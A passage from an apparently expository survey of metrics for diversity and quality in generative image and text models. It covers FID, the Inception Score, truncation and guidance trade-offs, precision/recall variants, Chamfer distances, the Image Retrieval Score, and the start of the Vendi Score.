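| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | FID |
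|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | 0 | 0.5 | 0² + 0.5² = 0.25 |
| Too spread out | 0 | 1.5 | 0² + 0.5² = 0.25 |
| Shifted | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5² + 0² = 0.25 |

The narrow model produces only typical outputs and has lost much of the variety in the real data. The spread-out model has more than enough variety, but many of its outputs are more extreme than real data usually are. The shifted model has the right amount of variety, but its outputs are centered in the wrong place. FID gives all three models the same score, though their developers need to fix different things. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of every score that reduces the comparison to one symmetric distance.

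A real model can have all three faults at once. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split FID into contributions from different directions in the space of Inception's activations and looked for concepts that matched the largest ones. They compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes, and got an FID of 14.6. One direction accounted for 24.0% of it, because the generated images were shifted towards simple compositions with a single subject. In a second direction (3.8%), associated with brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor settings, the generated images varied too little, with 0.56 times the variance of the photographs. In a third (2.5%), associated with food, they varied too much, with 1.16 times the variance. The concepts match the second and third directions only loosely, so these labels are less certain than the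 differences in variance.

Heusel and colleagues tested FID by adding increasing amounts of noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls and other distortions to photographs of celebrities. FID rose steadily with the damage, while the Inception Score wavered, stayed flat or moved in the wrong direction. In one test, they instead replaced up to three quarters of the faces with ImageNet photographs. This surely made the set more varied, yet FID got worse. That is reasonable if the goal is to resemble a set of faces. But it means FID improves with variety only up to the amount and kind found in the reference set, which conflicts with the requirement that a diversity measure not depend on the training data.

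### Settings that exchange variety for quality

Many generators have a setting that lets users trade variety for quality without retraining the model. This setting is useful for testing a score because the experimenter knows whether each property should rise or fall.

In GANs, the setting that trades variety for quality is truncation. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018), the BigGAN paper, introduced it as the "truncation trick". A GAN turns a list of random numbers into a picture. During training these numbers come from a bell curve, so most are near 0 and a few are far from it. To truncate, the user redraws any number farther from 0 than a chosen threshold until it falls within that distance. The model then receives only inputs like those most common in training, and the pictures get better and more alike. As the threshold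 approaches 0, the pictures converge on the most typical output.

Diffusion models have guidance instead. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a model to estimate the noise in a half-finished picture z both with a label c, such as "malamute", and without one, by hiding the label in a random share of the training examples. To make a picture, they combined the two estimates at each step:

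guided estimate = (1 + w) × estimate(z, c) − w × estimate(z)

When w is 0, this is the ordinary estimate for the label. As w grows, each step moves further in the direction that the label shifts the estimate. This roughly multiplies the probability of each picture by p(c|z)^w, so pictures that are clearly malamutes become more likely and odd ones less likely.

Ho and Salimans raised the guidance weight w from 0 to 4 on a model that made 128×128 ImageNet pictures. The Inception Score rose throughout, from 82 to 421, while FID improved from 7.27 to 2.43 at w = 0.3 and then worsened to 21.53. At w = 1, the pictures were individually better but less varied than without guidance, and the Inception Score had more than tripled, to 298. FID was 7.86, nearly the same as without guidance, so someone who saw only the FIDs would think the two settings about equally good.

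The loss of variety shows up when researchers measure variety separately from quality. When *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) raised guidance on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 3.5 to 7.5, the Vendi Score and recall both fell. Recall measures how much of the real data the outputs cover. The kind of variety lost seems to depend on when guidance is strong. According to *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025), strong guidance in the early steps reduces the broad differences between pictures, and in the late steps it reduces differences in detail. In one of its examples, pictures of a futuristic city made with strong late guidance contain nearly identical flying cars.

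The equivalent for language models is temperature. If the model gives the possible next words probabilities pᵢ, then at temperature T it uses

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose three words have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At temperature T = 0.5 these become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and the effective number of choices falls from 2.8 to 2.3. At T = 2 they become 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, which are closer to equal. A lower temperature gives safer and more repetitive writing. Temperature trades quality for variety less cleanly than truncation does, since Tevet and Berant found that raising it mostly changes wording and eventually produces nonsense.

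### What the scores do as truncation changes

Ravuri and Vinyals ran the clearest test of the two scores, using a version of BigGAN, a leading image generator in 2019. They generated a full replacement for the ImageNet training set at each of eight truncation settings, with lower settings giving less variety. To measure how useful the pictures were, they trained an image classifier on each generated set alone and tested it on real photographs. The table shows the share of real photographs that each classifier labeled correctly at five of the settings.

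| Truncation setting | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (least varied) | 20.75 | 339 | 5.1% |
| 0.6 | 12.41 | 300 | 25.5% |
| 1.0 | 7.42 | 215 | 39.1% |
| 1.5 | 11.78 | 109 | 42.7% |
| 2.0 (most varied) | 28.67 | 50 | 41.0% |
| Real photographs | 2.47 | 332 | 73.1% |

From the top row to the fifth, variety increases and the quality of individual pictures falls. A score that tracked either property alone would move in one direction, but FID improves until the setting reaches 1.0 and then worsens. The settings 0.6 and 1.5 have almost the same FID, although 0.6 gives good, repetitive pictures and 1.5 gives worse, more varied ones. Brock and colleagues had already explained that mild truncation improves FID because the pictures get better, and strong truncation worsens it because the pictures lose variety.

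The Inception Score keeps rising as variety falls. At a setting of 0.2, the generated pictures scored higher than real photographs, but a classifier trained on the generated pictures labeled only 5.1% of real photographs correctly. Across the settings, the correlation between the Inception Score and classifier accuracy was −0.86, so pictures with higher scores tended to be less useful for training. For FID the correlation was 0.16, so it was almost no help in predicting usefulness.

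Classifier accuracy also depends on both quality and variety, because a classifier can't learn from unrecognizable pictures. Measuring it requires labeled real data. Fowl and colleagues used the same truncation control to test their random-network score, which doesn't require those labels.

Ravuri and Vinyals found a stranger failure when they compressed the ImageNet photographs with another model, VQ-VAE-2, and reconstructed them. The reconstructions look nearly identical to the originals, so they keep almost all of the originals' quality and variety, and a classifier trained on them reached 69.9% accuracy. But their FID was 8.69 and their Inception Score 204, both slightly worse than BigGAN's at a truncation setting of 1.0. Apparently Inception's activations respond to small traces of the reconstruction that people barely notice, and these traces can affect the scores more than a large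 loss of variety does.

Low variety is harmless in some uses. When the researchers added generated pictures to the real training set instead of replacing it, only the least varied pictures improved the classifier. The right label was among its top five guesses roughly 0.2 percentage points more often. The real photographs already supplied the variety, so the quality of the added pictures probably mattered more.

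### Perplexity and joint scores for text

Perplexity is a common score for text. For a text of n words it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln p(wᵢ | the words before it) )

where a language model supplies the probabilities. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model has to choose from at each point. Researchers use it for two quite different purposes, and the difference matters for diversity.

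One way to use perplexity is to test a model on real text that it has not trained on, as Zekri, Uscidda and colleagues (2026) do with their text generators in *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots*. This penalizes poor coverage, because a model that neglects some kind of real writing gives that writing tiny probabilities and gets a very poor score. The score is a weaker measure of how good the model's own writing is. Ravuri and Vinyals likewise say that likelihood on test data, from which perplexity is calculated, implicitly reflects diversity but is a fairly poor guide to sample quality.

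The second purpose is to judge generated text. Another language model computes the text's perplexity, and a low value is taken as a sign of fluency. Garbled text gets a high value, but so does a good joke or an unusual plot, and the most predictable writing gets the best scores. Suppose a model writes a ten-word sentence and the judging model gives each word a probability of 0.1, for a perplexity of 10. The first model then repeats the sentence, and the judging model, with the first copy as context, gives each repeated word a probability of 0.9. The perplexity of the whole text falls to about 3.3, so repetition alone has made the score three times better.

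Repetition across separate texts does not change average perplexity, because a hundred copies of a story have the same average as one copy. Lowering the temperature usually lowers perplexity, since the generating model then picks likelier words. A developer who adjusts temperature to get the lowest perplexity will therefore tend to remove variety, and the score will not show the loss.

Some scores for text combine the two properties on purpose. Fowl and colleagues cite a 2019 proposal by Montahaei and colleagues that covers both quality and diversity by estimating the distance between a model's distribution and that of real text. The measure by Khoriaty and colleagues also combines them, by multiplying unpredictability by coherence. A dull, fluent model can therefore get the same score as a lively, incoherent one, since 0.4 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.4 are both 0.36.

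### Why people miss repetition

Repetition is harder to notice than an error like a fifth leg on a dog because a single image can't show it, which may have delayed the development of better scores. Dombrowski et al. (2025), in *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, argue that the problem is hard to see even when looking through a whole generated dataset. They measured diversity by using generated images as search queries and counting how many different real images these retrieved. None of the leading models they tested exceeded 77% of the diversity of its training data, although the quality of generated images was by then close to that of real ones.

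Even a careful viewer can miss a lot of repetition. If a generator can produce only 1,000 pictures, each equally often, someone who looks at 20 outputs has about an 83% chance of seeing no repeats. Near-copies are harder to spot than exact ones, and most users look at only a few pictures per request.

GAN training has the same problem. The network that learns to spot fakes examines one picture at a time, so it can't penalize a generator for producing the same picture repeatedly. Salimans and colleagues explain that this leads to collapse because, when the generator's outputs become similar, the feedback pushes them all towards the single picture that currently looks most realistic. They addressed this by giving the fake-spotting network information about how close each picture is to others in the same batch. In the same paper, they describe the Inception Score and recommend calculating it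 on about 50,000 samples because part of the score measures diversity.

### The case for one number

Combined scores remain in use despite these objections because they are practical. A single score always ranks two models, whereas separate figures for quality and variety give no overall ranking when each model wins on one. A single score also gives developers a simple rule for routine decisions. Heusel and colleagues, for example, stopped training their models when FID stopped improving.

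A single number is also necessary for training, because an optimizer needs one quantity to reduce. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, observe that the field had been improving FID indirectly for nearly a decade, and they trained generators on it directly. A reliable estimate of FID takes about 50,000 pictures, too many to process at each training step, so they kept a running record of the activations of recent pictures, used the whole record to compute the distance, and adjusted the model using only the latest batch of about 1,000. One generator that makes each picture in a single step reached an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet. The method also turned models that normally need many steps into good single-step ones, and visual quality improved. It helps that FID responds to both quality and variety, since a model that produced one beautiful picture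 over and over would get a very bad score.

The ranking is most trustworthy when one model is better in both respects, or when the gap is very large. BigGAN cut the best FID on ImageNet at 128×128 pixels from 18.65 to 7.4 and tripled the Inception Score, so few people would doubt that it was an improvement. A combined score also makes sense when the intended use determines how much quality and variety should each count. Ravuri and Vinyals give the example of a speech model, which needs coverage if it is used for speech recognition, because the recognizer must handle every way people talk, even in bad recordings, while a program that reads text aloud needs quality and can sound excellent in one voice. A formula with fixed weights can't suit both uses.

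FID becomes unreliable for ranking the best generators. Yang and colleagues list many recent generators with an FID of about 1.5 or lower, which is better than the 1.68 that real ImageNet photographs outside the training set score against it. Yet people can still tell the generated pictures from photographs. When Yang and colleagues trained versions of a model on distances computed with different networks, the version with the best FID was often not the best-looking. They propose dividing each network's distance by the distance that real photographs get, then averaging over several networks. Real photographs then score 1, and their best model scored 1.89 over six networks. It is much harder for a generator to match real photographs on this average, but the average still doesn't separate variety from quality.

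Training on the score makes this worse. *AdvFD* (2026) calls it "Fréchet hacking" when a model over-optimizes the activations used in its training objective but improves much more slowly on those of other networks.

Lee and Kim point out that the field also relies on FID to decide what counts as progress. Developers often judge a faster way of running a diffusion model by whether FID stays the same or falls. But on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO as the reference, stronger guidance and extra steps both raised a score for the quality of each picture and made FID worse. Two thirds of the increase in FID from extra steps came from the drift towards simple compositions. Extra steps also slightly narrowed the variation in many minor directions, and FID improved in those directions. A shortcut could therefore keep FID the same or lower it while making every picture worse.

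Brock and colleagues suggested computing FID and the Inception Score over a range of truncation settings and plotting one against the other. The curve shows how much one score worsens as the other improves, and it prevents a developer from picking only the most flattering setting. Ho and Salimans did the same with guidance strength. This is only a partial remedy, because neither score measures variety alone.

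## Can realism and coverage be measured separately against real data?

FID compares the mean and spread of two sets of activations, and it can give the same score to a model with repetitive outputs and a model with unrealistic ones. Two separate scores, precision and recall, can distinguish these models. Precision is the share of a model's outputs that resemble real data, so it measures fidelity. Recall is the share of the real data that the model's outputs cover, so it measures diversity. The terms come from work on search engines, where precision is the share of results that are relevant and recall is the share of relevant pages that the search finds.

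Precision and recall separate poor realism from poor coverage in clear cases. But their exact values depend on choices that have little to do with the model, and researchers keep finding simple situations where they fail.

### A curve of precision and recall

Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, compared two GANs that generated handwritten digits and both had an FID of 49. One produced clear digits but left out some of the ten, while the other produced all ten badly. A classifier was on average 96.7% confident about which digit the first model had generated, against 88.6% for the second.

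Precision and recall are easy to define when a model omits something altogether. Suppose the real data are half terriers and half poodles. A model that generates only realistic terriers has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. How to score a model that generates 90% terriers and 10% poodles is less obvious. The imbalance could count as too few poodles, which is a loss of recall, or too many terriers, which is a loss of precision.

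Sajjadi and colleagues avoid the choice by giving a whole curve of answers. Let P(x) be the share of kind x in the real data and Q(x) its share in the model's outputs. Each positive number λ gives one point on the curve:

precision(λ) = Σ min( λP(x), Q(x) )

recall(λ) = Σ min( P(x), Q(x)/λ )

For the model with 90% terriers, three of the points are:

| λ | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1 | 0.56 |
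| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

In the top row, all of the model's outputs count as good, but they cover only 56% of the real data, and the missing 44% are poodles. In the bottom row, the outputs cover all the real data, but a fifth of them would be enough, and the rest are surplus terriers.

Real images don't come in categories with known shares, so Sajjadi and colleagues put the real and generated images through Inception, sorted them together into 20 clusters, and used each set's share of each cluster. They tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs by treating five of the ten classes as the real data. A set with only four of those classes and a set with all five plus an extra one had similar FIDs but very different precision-recall curves. They also compared seven types of GAN with variational autoencoders, a kind of generator known for blurry pictures. The autoencoders generally had lower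 precision, higher recall, or both, as practitioners had long suspected.

### Drawing balls around the samples

A curve is awkward to report, and it has a worse problem. If a model packs many outputs into a small region, as a collapsed or heavily truncated model does, they can form clusters that contain no real images, and precision comes out wrongly low. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, raise both objections and go back to two plain numbers. Their method estimates the region that each set occupies:

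1. Turn equal numbers of real and generated images into embeddings, using a network trained to recognize objects.
2. Draw a ball around each real image, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbor among the real images.
3. Join the balls. Together they are an estimate of the support of the real data.
4. Do the same for the generated images.

An image y is inside the region of a set X if, for at least one x in X,

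‖y − x‖ ≤ r(x)

where r(x) is the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbor in X. With M generated and N real images, the scores are

precision = (generated images inside the real region) / M

recall = (real images inside the generated region) / N

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues use k = 3 and 50,000 images of each kind. A larger k makes the balls bigger and raises both scores.

For example, suppose k = 1 and the embedding is a single number, so each picture is a point on a line. Three real terriers lie at 4, 5 and 6, and two real poodles at 40 and 42. A model draws four terriers, at 4.5, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.7, and a malformed animal at 20. The balls around the real pictures run from 3 to 5, 4 to 6, 5 to 7, 38 to 42 and 40 to 44. All four generated terriers fall inside at least one of these balls and the malformed animal falls inside none, so precision is 4/5 = 0.8. The balls around the generated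 pictures contain the three real terriers but neither poodle, so recall is 3/5 = 0.6.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tried the method on four versions of StyleGAN, a GAN that generates faces. Version A was heavily truncated and produced excellent but similar faces, so it had high precision and low recall. Version B had more variety and slightly worse faces, and version C, which StyleGAN's developers had tuned for the best FID, went further in the same direction. Version D kept the variety, but nearly every face was visibly broken, and precision fell sharply. B and D had almost the same FID, though it is hard to think of a use for which D would be better. The curve method gave A the lowest precision of the four and rated the others as nearly perfect.

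BigGAN had very low recall on the classes "lemon" and "broccoli", although its FIDs for them were good. Real pictures of lemons don't vary much, so a model can miss most of the variation and still have a good FID.

The two numbers also help developers see the effect of a design decision. StyleGAN has a layer meant to increase variation, and removing it raised precision but lowered recall. FID scores tended to be better for the designs with high recall, so a developer who looked only at FID would be choosing variety over quality, perhaps without knowing it.

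Recall measures only the range of a model's outputs, as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues acknowledge. In one experiment they replaced a random subset of StyleGAN's inputs with the average input, which makes the model return its most typical face, and recall went up slightly. A model that draws a poodle once in a thousand pictures can get the same recall as one that draws poodles half the time, so this version of recall ignores balance, which the precision-recall curve takes into account. Sykes, Simon and Rabin (2024), in *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models*, point out that most later versions also measure only the extreme ends of the curve, and show how to recover the rest.

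### Density and coverage

A single bad output can make recall far too high. In the example, the malformed animal at 20 has its nearest generated neighbor at 5.7, so its ball reaches up to 34.3. If the animal were at 24 instead, the ball would reach 42.3 and contain both poodles, and recall would rise from 0.6 to 1, although the model has never generated a poodle.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) describe this weakness and several others in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*. When they drew the "real" and "generated" points from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian, precision was 0.68 and recall 0.67, although a perfect match should score close to 1. Recall also did not detect the gradual loss of modes, and k = 3 and the 50,000 images were chosen without a stated justification.

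Their replacement draws balls only around the real images, which contain fewer outliers:

density = (1 / kM) × Σ (number of real balls that contain generated image j), summed over all M generated images

coverage = (number of real balls that contain at least one generated image) / N

In the example, each generated terrier lies in two real balls and the malformed animal lies in none, so density is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 0)/5 = 1.6. Density exceeds 1 when a model concentrates its outputs where real data are densest. Coverage is 3/5 = 0.6, and moving the malformed animal to 24 doesn't change it.

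Coverage also has a known expected value for a perfect model, which gives a basis for choosing k. If real and generated images come from the same distribution and are equal in number, each of the images closest to a real image is equally likely to be real or generated. The real image's ball contains no generated image only if the k closest images are all real, which happens with probability about (1/2)^k. Expected coverage is therefore about 1 − 1/2^k for any kind of data. Naeem and colleagues wanted at least 0.95 and chose k = 5, which gives 0.969.

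Adding the most distorted StyleGAN pictures back to a set that excluded them raised recall by more than 11% for celebrity faces and more than 15% for bedrooms, but raised coverage by less than 2%. As the share of zeros in a set of handwritten digits increased step by step, recall hardly changed until more than 90% of the digits were zeros, while coverage fell gradually throughout.

### Six requirements and fourteen checks

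Other researchers found further faults and proposed further pairs of scores, each tested mainly on the fault it was meant to fix. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, put six of these pairs through the same tests. They begin with six requirements for a score:

1. Purpose: it should measure something useful in itself, explain how generated data differ from real data, or stand in for something impractical to measure.
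2. Hyperparameters: it should have few adjustable settings, with clear effects.
3. Data: it should need no more real data than people usually have. They set the limit at 1,000 items.
4. Bounds: it should have a clear best and worst value.
5. Invariance: it should not change when the data change in a way that doesn't matter, such as a switch from meters to feet.
6. Computation: it should be quick to calculate.

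The list overlaps only a little with the five requirements of Fowl and colleagues. It doesn't include independence from the training data, since all six pairs compare outputs with real data.

The tests use artificial data with known right answers, mostly clouds of points in up to 64 dimensions, and a program checks whether each score passes. The diversity scores tested were recall, coverage and four others. Integrated β-recall uses one large ball in a space learned from the real data. Recall cover measures whether there are enough generated points near each real one. Symmetric recall is the lower of recall and coverage. Probabilistic recall replaces the in-or-out decision with a probability.

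Fourteen checks concerned purpose. All six diversity scores passed two, in which the generated cloud moved away from the real one, and all six failed five others. They did not distinguish rounded numbers from unrounded ones or detect a large difference in one dimension when many others were identical. They also gave the wrong values for two overlapping cubes, which counts as two checks, and failed the check for mode collapse. The table shows the other seven.

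| Check | Recall | Coverage | β-recall | Recall cover | Symmetric recall | Probabilistic recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stray point added | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Generated cloud too narrow or too wide | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Surfaces of two spheres of different size | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Too few modes, then too many | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass |
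| Modes dropped one at a time | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Nine of ten modes fade together | fail | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| A ball surrounded by a ring | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| **Purpose checks passed, of 14** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| **Passed by the matching fidelity score** | 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The diversity scores' failure on the mode collapse check is less serious than it sounds, because the check uses the term in an unusual way. The real data form two separate clusters, and the generated data form one wide cluster that covers both. Räisä and colleagues accept two behaviors from a diversity score as the real clusters move apart. It can stay the same, because the wide cluster still covers all the real data, or it can fall, because fewer outputs land where the real data are concentrated. To pass, a score must do one or the other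 consistently in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions. No diversity score did, although all six fidelity scores passed. The table has separate checks for mode collapse in the usual sense, where a model neglects some modes. These checks cover modes that drop out or fade, and probabilistic recall passed all of them.

The pass marks are also strict. A score must pass in every dimension tested, and where the right value is known, the score must generally come within 0.05 of it. The checks used about 1,000 points, whereas Kynkäänniemi and colleagues designed their recall measure for 50,000. Some failures may therefore be near misses, or problems that shrink with more data.

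Räisä and colleagues conclude that no existing score can establish whether a model is good, as opposed to better than another. In 64 dimensions, the fidelity score paired with β-recall never rose much above 0.5 even for a perfect match, although a score of 0.5 indicates bad data in fewer dimensions. Density reached about 200 in some checks where the generated data were wrong. All the scores changed with the size of the dataset, many of them even at around 10,000 items. To detect lost or invented modes, they recommend probabilistic precision and recall, together with the precision of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues.

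They also answer three objections. The first is that artificial data are unrealistic. They reply that simple data let them isolate one fault at a time and know the right answer, and that a score that fails on simple cases probably won't work on complicated ones. This is convincing for stray points and fading modes, which real datasets certainly have, but less so for a ball inside a ring, which may have no counterpart in a set of photographs. The other two objections are that a particular check may be irrelevant or may be flawed. They reply that every score failed so many checks that removing a few would not make any score reliable.

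The third objection is that an imperfect score can be useful, and that a long list of tests could lead reviewers to reject good new ideas. Räisä and colleagues agree that a score need not pass every test, but they ask that people know which faults a score has and whether their own data would trigger them. They think this calls for a good deal of care because real data are likely to contain several difficulties at once.

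### Distances without balls

In November 2026, Vashist and colleagues traced many of these faults to the balls, which can contain a lot of empty space. In their simplest example, the real data are the five corners of a regular pentagon, and the generated data are the corners of a slightly larger pentagon, turned by 36 degrees, plus a point in the middle. The two sets share no points. But with k = 1, every point of each set falls inside a ball of the other, so precision, recall, coverage and the symmetric versions are all 1, and density is 2.5. The Fréchet distance, the formula behind FID, is 0 because both sets have the same mean and covariance.

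Because five points may be too few to estimate anything, Vashist and colleagues ran a test on 5,000 photographs. They compressed each photograph, added noise to the compressed version, and reconstructed it, which left visible damage. At all six noise levels, precision and recall stayed at 1.00. Density fell from 1.21 to 1.18 and coverage from 1.00 to 0.99. On ImageNet photographs, with Inception as the network, precision fell only to 0.96.

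The proposed alternative drops the question of whether an image is in or out and reports distances:

Chamfer-Fidelity = average distance from each generated image to its nearest real image

Chamfer-Coverage = average distance from each real image to its nearest generated image

Lower is better for both scores, and 0 is perfect. A more general version averages over the K nearest images instead of one. The name comes from a standard way of comparing three-dimensional shapes, which adds the two averages together. Keeping the averages separate distinguishes realism from coverage. The pentagons score 0.72 and 0.66 when the corners of the real one are at distance 1 from the center.

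In the terrier example, Chamfer-Fidelity is 3.08, nearly all of it due to the malformed animal, and Chamfer-Coverage is 8.6, nearly all of it due to the missing poodles. Moving the malformed animal from 20 to 24 improves Chamfer-Coverage to 7.0, because the animal is now closer to the poodles. So a bad output can still make the model look more varied than it is, though less than it does with recall.

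On the damaged photographs, Chamfer-Fidelity worsened steadily from 31.38 to 34.96, as it should. Chamfer-Coverage also worsened, from 31.40 to 35.03. Vashist and colleagues count this as another success, but that is doubtful because the damaged set contained a version of every original photograph, so it had lost quality but arguably no variety. A recall of 1.00 is defensible here, but the precision of 1.00 is clearly wrong. The new coverage score seems to measure some of the quality it was supposed to leave out.

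#### Should a score improve with more samples?

Vashist and colleagues also simulated a perfect generator by using real ImageNet photographs as the "generated" set. They compared sets of 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 photographs with 10,000 reference photographs, except for FID, where the reference was the whole training set.

| Photographs in the set | FID | Precision | Recall | Chamfer-Fidelity | Chamfer-Coverage |
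|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.13 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 10.59 | 10.57 |
| 30,000 | 1.37 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 10.60 | 9.90 |
| 50,000 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 10.61 | 9.56 |

Precision was 0.51 for all three sets. FID and Chamfer-Coverage improved with more photographs, while recall stayed flat. Vashist and colleagues regard the flat recall as a fault, because each real photograph has a closer match in a larger set.

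Räisä and colleagues take the opposite view. In their checks, a score fails if it keeps changing as the number of generated items grows. The disagreement is about whether the score should describe the set or the model. A score for the set should improve with more photographs, since fifty thousand cover more than ten thousand, but a score for the model should stay the same, since the imaginary generator is the same in all three rows. Comparing models with Chamfer-Coverage therefore requires sets of equal size. Going from 10,000 to 50,000 photographs improved the score by about 10%, as much as some serious faults worsen it.

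One such fault is imbalance. Vashist and colleagues took 50,000 real photographs and raised the share that came from 100 of the 1,000 classes from 10% to 90%. Chamfer-Coverage worsened from 10.09 to 11.14, but recall rose from 0.711 to 0.740 when it should have fallen. Recall also failed on exact copies. When each photograph appeared five times, its nearest neighbors were its own copies, so the balls shrank to nothing and recall was 0. Chamfer-Coverage worsened only from 10.09 to 10.53. When Vashist and colleagues removed whole classes, both scores worsened, as they should have.

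#### What the new distance changes, and what is missing

Vashist and colleagues scored many recent ImageNet generators on 100,000 images each. StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, and DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model, have similar FIDs (2.09 and 1.92), but DiT-XL/2 does much better on the new distances, where lower is better. It scores 58.00 for fidelity and 53.91 for coverage, while StyleGAN-XL scores 76.17 and 62.56. Several models that generate an image in one or a few steps have better FIDs than DiT-XL/2 but do worse on both distances, although the coverage gap is sometimes small.

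The results also bear on training directly on FID, which Yang and colleagues introduced. This training lowered the FID of one of their generators, JiT-H, from 1.65 to 0.39, but both of its Chamfer scores got worse. Another, pMF-H, improved on all three scores. A large drop in FID can evidently come with or without a real improvement.

Vashist and colleagues tested the new distance only on images and did not compare it with human judgments, so the evidence that it ranks models correctly is mostly that it agrees with common beliefs about them. Its scores also have no natural scale. Real photographs scored about 10.6 for fidelity with Inception and about 32 with another network, DINOv2, so a score such as 58 means little by itself. Räisä and colleagues found the same problem with bounds in the older scores.

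### Counting the real images that come back

The Image Retrieval Score of Dombrowski et al. is easier to interpret. They compare a generator to a die that supposedly has 1,000 sides. If 1,000 rolls show only ten different numbers, the claim is surely false. For images, each generated picture is a roll, and its nearest training image is the number that comes up:

Image Retrieval Score = (different training images retrieved) / (all training images)

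Even a perfect generator would miss some training images in a limited number of tries. With as many draws as there are training images, it would miss about 37% of them by chance. Dombrowski et al. therefore estimate how many different training images the model would eventually retrieve if it kept generating. If 50 generated pictures retrieve 30 different training images, the most likely total is about 43. The calculation assumes that the model draws each image it has learned equally often, so a model that draws some much more often than others gets a lower score.

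The method depends on a network to decide which training image is nearest, and Dombrowski et al. found the most trouble in this step. They tested nine networks on real images alone. Real test images should retrieve nearly as many different training images as chance predicts, but with all nine networks they retrieved far fewer, so even real data measured as not diverse. The same networks, including Inception, supply the embeddings for FID, precision and recall, so those scores probably have the same problem.

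The networks also differed on which images are alike. On ImageNet, five or more of the nine picked the same nearest image in only 3.4% of cases. In those cases, Inception matched the majority 74% of the time and a network called SwAV matched it 89% of the time. Dombrowski et al. chose SwAV for their score because it matched the majority most often across five datasets, although agreement among networks doesn't prove that a match is right.

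Dombrowski et al. correct for the shortfall by dividing the score of the generated images by the score of real ones. In one case, 1,277 real frames from heart ultrasound videos retrieved 1,159 different training videos out of 7,465, which implies an eventual score of 86%. Frames from a generator retrieved only 692, which implies 12.3%. Dividing 12.3% by 86% gives a corrected score of 14.3%.

The corrected score did well in a test with a known answer. Dombrowski et al. removed classes from a set of real ImageNet photographs, and the score stayed almost proportional to the number of classes left. It reached 100% with all the classes present, while recall leveled off at about 80%. Coverage reached 97% but was much too high when few classes remained.

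The Image Retrieval Score also showed differences between models that were barely visible in other metrics. Within the EDM-2 family of diffusion models, it rose from 46% for the smallest model to 75% for the largest, while recall rose only from 0.65 to 0.71 and FID fell only from 3.79 to 2.87. An older model, LDM, had a coverage of 0.83 but an Image Retrieval Score of 16%. Nobody has shown which of these two figures is closer to the diversity a person would see.

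The percentages are not literal proportions, because they can exceed 100%. On a set of faces, a generator designed to reproduce the variety of its training images scored 151%. Even a badly drawn image retrieves some training image, because the score sets no limit on the distance between them. This keeps quality out of the score, but it also lets malformed images count towards variety.

The reference set determines what kind of variety the score measures. To test for gender bias, Dombrowski et al. had an image generator draw equal numbers of men and women in several jobs and used those pictures as the reference. They then asked for the same jobs without naming a gender. The score was about 50% in every case, as one would expect if nearly all the pictures showed one gender. When the training set is the reference, the ideal model is one that has memorized every training image and reproduces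 each equally often. This is one reason some researchers prefer to measure variety without reference data.

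## Can variety be measured without the training data?

A program that stores its training photographs and returns all of them gets perfect scores if those photographs are also the reference set, with an FID of 0 and a recall and coverage of 1. This is true even if the training set is a thousand photographs of one terrier. Avoiding this result is one reason Fowl and colleagues want a measure that ignores the training data.

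Another reason is that some generators, such as the GANs SinGAN and ConSinGAN, learn from a single photograph. They learn how its patches fit together and rearrange them into new pictures, which users hope will be more varied than the original. The version of FID for single-image models compares each output with the training picture, so an exact copy gets the best possible score and added variety can't improve it. Fowl and colleagues generated 200 pictures from each of several ImageNet photographs and used their random-network score, which needs no reference set, to compare the two models. In many cases SinGAN's pictures were more varied than those of ConSinGAN, which trains faster.

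Suppose a training set contains four breeds of dog in equal numbers. One model copies it, and another draws the same four breeds and two more, all equally often. Both models produce all four training breeds, so coverage is 1 for each. The effective number of breeds is 4 for the first model and 6 for the second, and we can calculate it from the outputs alone.

Outsiders often can't see a model's training data, and Pasarkar and Dieng (2024) note in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* that more and more training sets are closed.

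A measure of variety that leaves out the training data cannot detect copying, because that requires comparing the outputs with the originals. A model that copies gets the same score as the data it copied.

### From species to similarities

The effective number of species, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), needs no reference set, but someone has to sort the outputs into kinds first, and the formula treats all kinds as equally different. Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, remove both restrictions by starting from a similarity function. Their method has four steps:

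1. Score the similarity of every pair among the n outputs and put the scores in a table K with n rows and n columns. Each output has similarity 1 with itself.
2. Divide every entry by n.
3. Find the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the result.
4. Put the eigenvalues into the ecologists' formula in place of the species' shares:

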